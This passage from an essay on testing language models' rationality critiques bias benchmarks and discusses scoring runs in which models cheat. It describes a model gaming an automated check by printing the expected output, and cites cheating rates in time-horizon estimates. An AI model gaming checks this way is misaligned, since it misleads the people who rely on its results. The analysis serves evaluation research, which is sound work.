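The scheme classifies an answer as biased or unbiased regardless of whether it is correct, and it needs a norm for each bias. Some norms are hard to dispute. In one of the study's examples, a patient chooses between a surgeon with an 11 percent mortality rate and one with an 83 percent success rate. The first surgeon's patients survive 89 percent of the time, so anyone who prefers the second because "success" sounds better has made a mistake.

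Two of the other illustrations are less convincing. In one, a player can take 100 coins for certain or gamble on an 80 percent chance of winning 200 and a 20 percent chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, and the study counts the safe choice as biased. But a player who needs 100 coins for the last train home does better to take them. Expected utility theory allows this caution because it doesn't require people to maximise coins.

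In the second example, a therapist and an electrician are in a room, one in overalls and boots, the other in a shirt and dress trousers. Picking the person in the shirt as the therapist counts as biased, on the ground that either person is equally likely to be the therapist, but clothes are evidence. Suppose that 60 percent of electricians and 1 percent of therapists wear overalls, and that 90 percent of therapists and 20 percent of electricians wear a shirt and dress trousers. The relative likelihood that the electrician is the one in overalls is then 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, against 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 for the reverse. The first arrangement is 270 times as likely, so the "biased" answer is right by probability theory.

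An earlier test goes wrong in a similar way. In *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise*, Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave older models 240 classic problems, including card selection. One problem describes a person from a group of 995 farmers and 5 doctors who wears a stethoscope and is an expert in medicine. The answer marked correct is "farmer", because the problem is meant to catch people who ignore how common farmers are. But this marking ignores how rarely farmers wear stethoscopes. If four of the doctors fit the description, "farmer" is the better answer only if more than four of the farmers, or about one in 250, fit it too.

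A norm can also be sound for people but unsuitable for an AI system. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by refusing to cooperate but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. When the game is played once or for a fixed number of rounds, the benchmark counts refusal as rational. When the game has no fixed end, the benchmark rewards players for reaching an efficient result together. Game theorists draw this distinction because players in an open-ended game can punish each other later for refusing. Even so, a model that always cooperates will look irrational in one part of the benchmark and rational in another.

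The first norm is doubtful because the players in these games are copies of a single model. Copies are likely to make the same choice, so those that help can do better on average than those that refuse, as helpers did among animals that mostly met their own type. If the copies are alike enough, an evidential decision theorist would therefore help, but a causal decision theorist would still refuse because one copy's choice doesn't affect the other's. Decision theorists are divided on this question, but the benchmark treats it as settled, even though the answer matters more between copies than it usually does between strangers.

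Zhou and colleagues also have models fill in questionnaires written for people, such as one about how much the respondent enjoys thinking, and use the answers to score the models' rationality. A person who answers is at least drawing on years of thinking, but a model could give the same answer because articulate people in its training text tend to say they enjoy thinking.

A model's training history also affects what a correct answer shows about its reasoning. Wason's card problem has appeared in textbooks for decades, so a model may pick the correct cards from memory. Musawi and Lu address this by generating new ciphers, and card problems could similarly use unfamiliar rules. As another precaution, *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) tests evidence gathering separately from the conclusions drawn from the evidence. It also warns that people may take a similarity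 between humans and models on one narrow task as a sign of a much broader similarity.

On the history view, Cosmides and Tooby would judge a mind by the problem it evolved to solve. If the corresponding problem for a pretrained model is predicting what people write, then the strange result is that a model succeeds on these benchmarks by reproducing human fallacies where people would commit them. On the performance view, the score means little until we know where the model will be used, since a heuristic can suit one environment and not another. A defender of independent standards has to review the test item by item, and will keep the surgeons item and discard the stethoscope item. That seems the best way to treat these benchmarks, though it is slow and doesn't produce a single percentage to report.

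### A score that depends on cheating

Sometimes a model cheats even though the scoring is clear. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In a June 2026 post, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated count as failures, about 71 hours if they are discarded, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR doesn't regard any of these estimates as robust.

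An invented set of results shows how a rule about cheating can move the estimate so far. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of each of three lengths:

| Length of task | Honest successes | Cheating runs | Honest failures | Success rate if cheating fails | Success rate if cheating is discarded | Success rate if cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 12 | 4 | 4 | 60% | 75% | 80% |
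| 32 hours | 8 | 6 | 6 | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| 128 hours | 4 | 9 | 7 | 20% | 36% | 65% |

The success rate falls below half between 8 and 32 hours under the first rule and between 32 and 128 hours under the second. Under the third, it is still above half at 128 hours. The three estimates will be further apart for models that cheat more often on long tasks.

Discarding the doubtful runs is fair only if the model would have done as well in them as in the others. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, discarding those runs removes tasks it would have failed, and the honest success rate in the bottom row could be as low as 20 percent rather than 36. If it cheats to save effort on tasks it could have done, the honest rate could be as high as 65 percent. We can't tell from the scores alone why it cheats.

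The right way to score runs in which a model cheats depends partly on what the tester wants to know. A company that wants a program written should count cheating as failure, because it doesn't get its program. But this gives the lowest score, and someone worried about what the model could do if it tried would be unwise to rely on it, since the model may have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on.

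A model that cheats can still reason well. Suppose it notices that the automatic check tests only a program's output, infers that a program which prints the expected output will pass, and writes one. Each step follows from the one before. If the model's goal is to pass the check, it has reasoned well about means, and even a strict defender of independent standards could object only that it broke its instructions or misled whoever reads the result. If its goal is to do the task it was given, the same steps are a failure of practical rationality because they don't serve that goal.

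On the simple history view, cheating counts as rational if training rewarded it. If the checks in training were never open to cheating, training favored neither honest nor dishonest policies, since both would have received identical scores. On the performance view, we must decide what the results are worth before we can say which program is best, and we can't use the reward as that value because the cheating obtained it. On all three views, the tester therefore has to state what counted as doing the task. If the task was to write a program, that standard might be a second set of checks that the model never sees, or the judgment of an engineer who reads the code.

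### Discounting what a model says

A tester could also ask the model whether it did the task honestly or why it answered as it did. Many people dismiss such replies because training caused them. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines this as one of two common arguments against ascribing minds to language models.

The other case rests on uneven performance. If a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's, the tutor will suspect that she memorised the answers. A model that solves one version of a problem but fails a trivial variation raises the same suspicion. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such failures are evidence, but say they may have other causes. Models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive the word in pieces such as "str", "aw" and "berry", which is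 closer to a problem with perception than with arithmetic. People have lapses too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two" even though they know that the ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes from this that they can't understand questions.

According to the argument from causes, which the paper calls the "etiological strategy", a model's behaviour can be explained by its origins, such as training to predict human text, and this leaves less reason to suppose that the model believes or wants anything. This argument doesn't depend on the model's failures. Grzankowski and colleagues find that neither this argument nor the one from failures settles the matter, and that both tend to assume what they are supposed to prove. They think our everyday practice gives us some reason to ascribe states such as beliefs and desires to these systems, though later evidence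 could overturn that reason. They urge more caution about ascribing conscious experience.

The argument from causes doesn't seem decisive, because a causal history and a belief explain different things. Selection explains why rats readily connect taste with illness, and what a particular rat learned explains why it avoids a particular taste. Training explains why the Othello network has a part that tracks the board, and the state of that part explains the network's next prediction. Someone who says "it only says that because of its training" has to show that the training works without producing anything like a belief, which is the point in dispute.

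The argument from training history is stronger as a warning about evidence. A statement supports a conclusion only if the speaker would be less likely to make it if the conclusion were false. Suppose a chatbot looks at a photograph of a car park and says that there are eight cars. Training caused it to say so, but it would probably have said nine if there had been nine cars, so its answer is good evidence. If it says that it enjoys the conversation, however, its training gives us reason to doubt the evidence. Its training text is full of people saying such things, and human raters may have liked hearing them, so it might well say this whether or not it enjoys anything. That makes the statement nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't show that the statement is false.

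Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applies this discount to its own work. Its constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the company uses the document in training. Anthropic acknowledges there that this training shapes Claude's endorsement of the constitution, so it doesn't treat the endorsement as strong evidence that it got things right. Anthropic also says it wants to know where Claude disagrees.

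A trained model's objection can be stronger evidence than its approval, as some invented figures show. Suppose a model approves of 98 percent of sound documents and 95 percent of flawed ones, and objects to the rest. A reader who thinks a document is 50 percent likely to be sound should raise that to only about 51 percent if the model approves, but lower it to about 29 percent if the model objects. Objections are more informative because training discouraged them. This would no longer hold if developers had also trained the model to object occasionally, since its objections might then have little to do with flaws.

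The origin of a model's objection matters much less when the objection comes with an argument that a reader can check. If the objection is that two clauses of a document contradict each other, the reader can look at the clauses and see whether they do, however the model came to raise it. Similarly, measurements can support a chemist's idea that first came in a dream. Discounting an objection because of its origin is appropriate when the reader would have to trust the model.

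People's approval of their own principles also has a history, and Street's argument relies on that history. We can't raise the same child twice to see how a different upbringing would change that approval, but a developer could train one copy of a model on the document and another on a version with a planted flaw, then ask each copy what it thinks of the version it was trained on. If both approve equally often, their approval carries no information about the flaw. If the second copy objects much more often, its training has left it with some ability to judge.

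On the performance view, the results of such an experiment would measure how reliable the model's approval is, which is all there is to know. A defender of independent standards would also want to see the second copy's reasons, because the copy might object to the right clause on absurd grounds. On a history view like Graham's, warrant depends on what the approval was selected for. If training strengthened the approval only because it matched the document, the approval doesn't have the function of tracking whether the document is sound, and it would lack warrant even if the document were excellent. The experiment could not change that, though it might give a developer good reason to start listening to the model.

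### Choosing what to test

Knowing how a model was trained is most useful before testing starts. Suppose a clinic tests a model with 200 questions, and 2 percent of its patients have conditions that the training text rarely mentions. If the clinic picks questions at random from its records, about four will concern those conditions. A model that fails half the time on those conditions and 2 percent of the time on the rest will make about six mistakes, two of them on the rare conditions, and nobody will notice a pattern.

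The cipher results suggest instead asking 100 questions about common conditions and 100 about rare ones. The model would then make about 2 mistakes in the first group and 50 in the second. Its error rate, weighted by the number of patients, is still only about 3 percent, but the clinic has learned that it can use the model for most patients and should send those with rare conditions to a specialist.

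In this test, the training history only determined how to divide the questions, and the error rates came from comparing the answers with the correct diagnoses. A developer can explain the 50 mistakes by pointing out that rare conditions hardly appear in the training text, but they are still mistakes, just as a gambler's errors are still errors even though his ancestors never saw a casino. If the model had made only 2 mistakes in the second group, the clinic would have no reason to judge it worse because of its training text. Similarly, the second-letter acronyms were worth testing because they are rare in internet text, but o1 got nearly all of them right.
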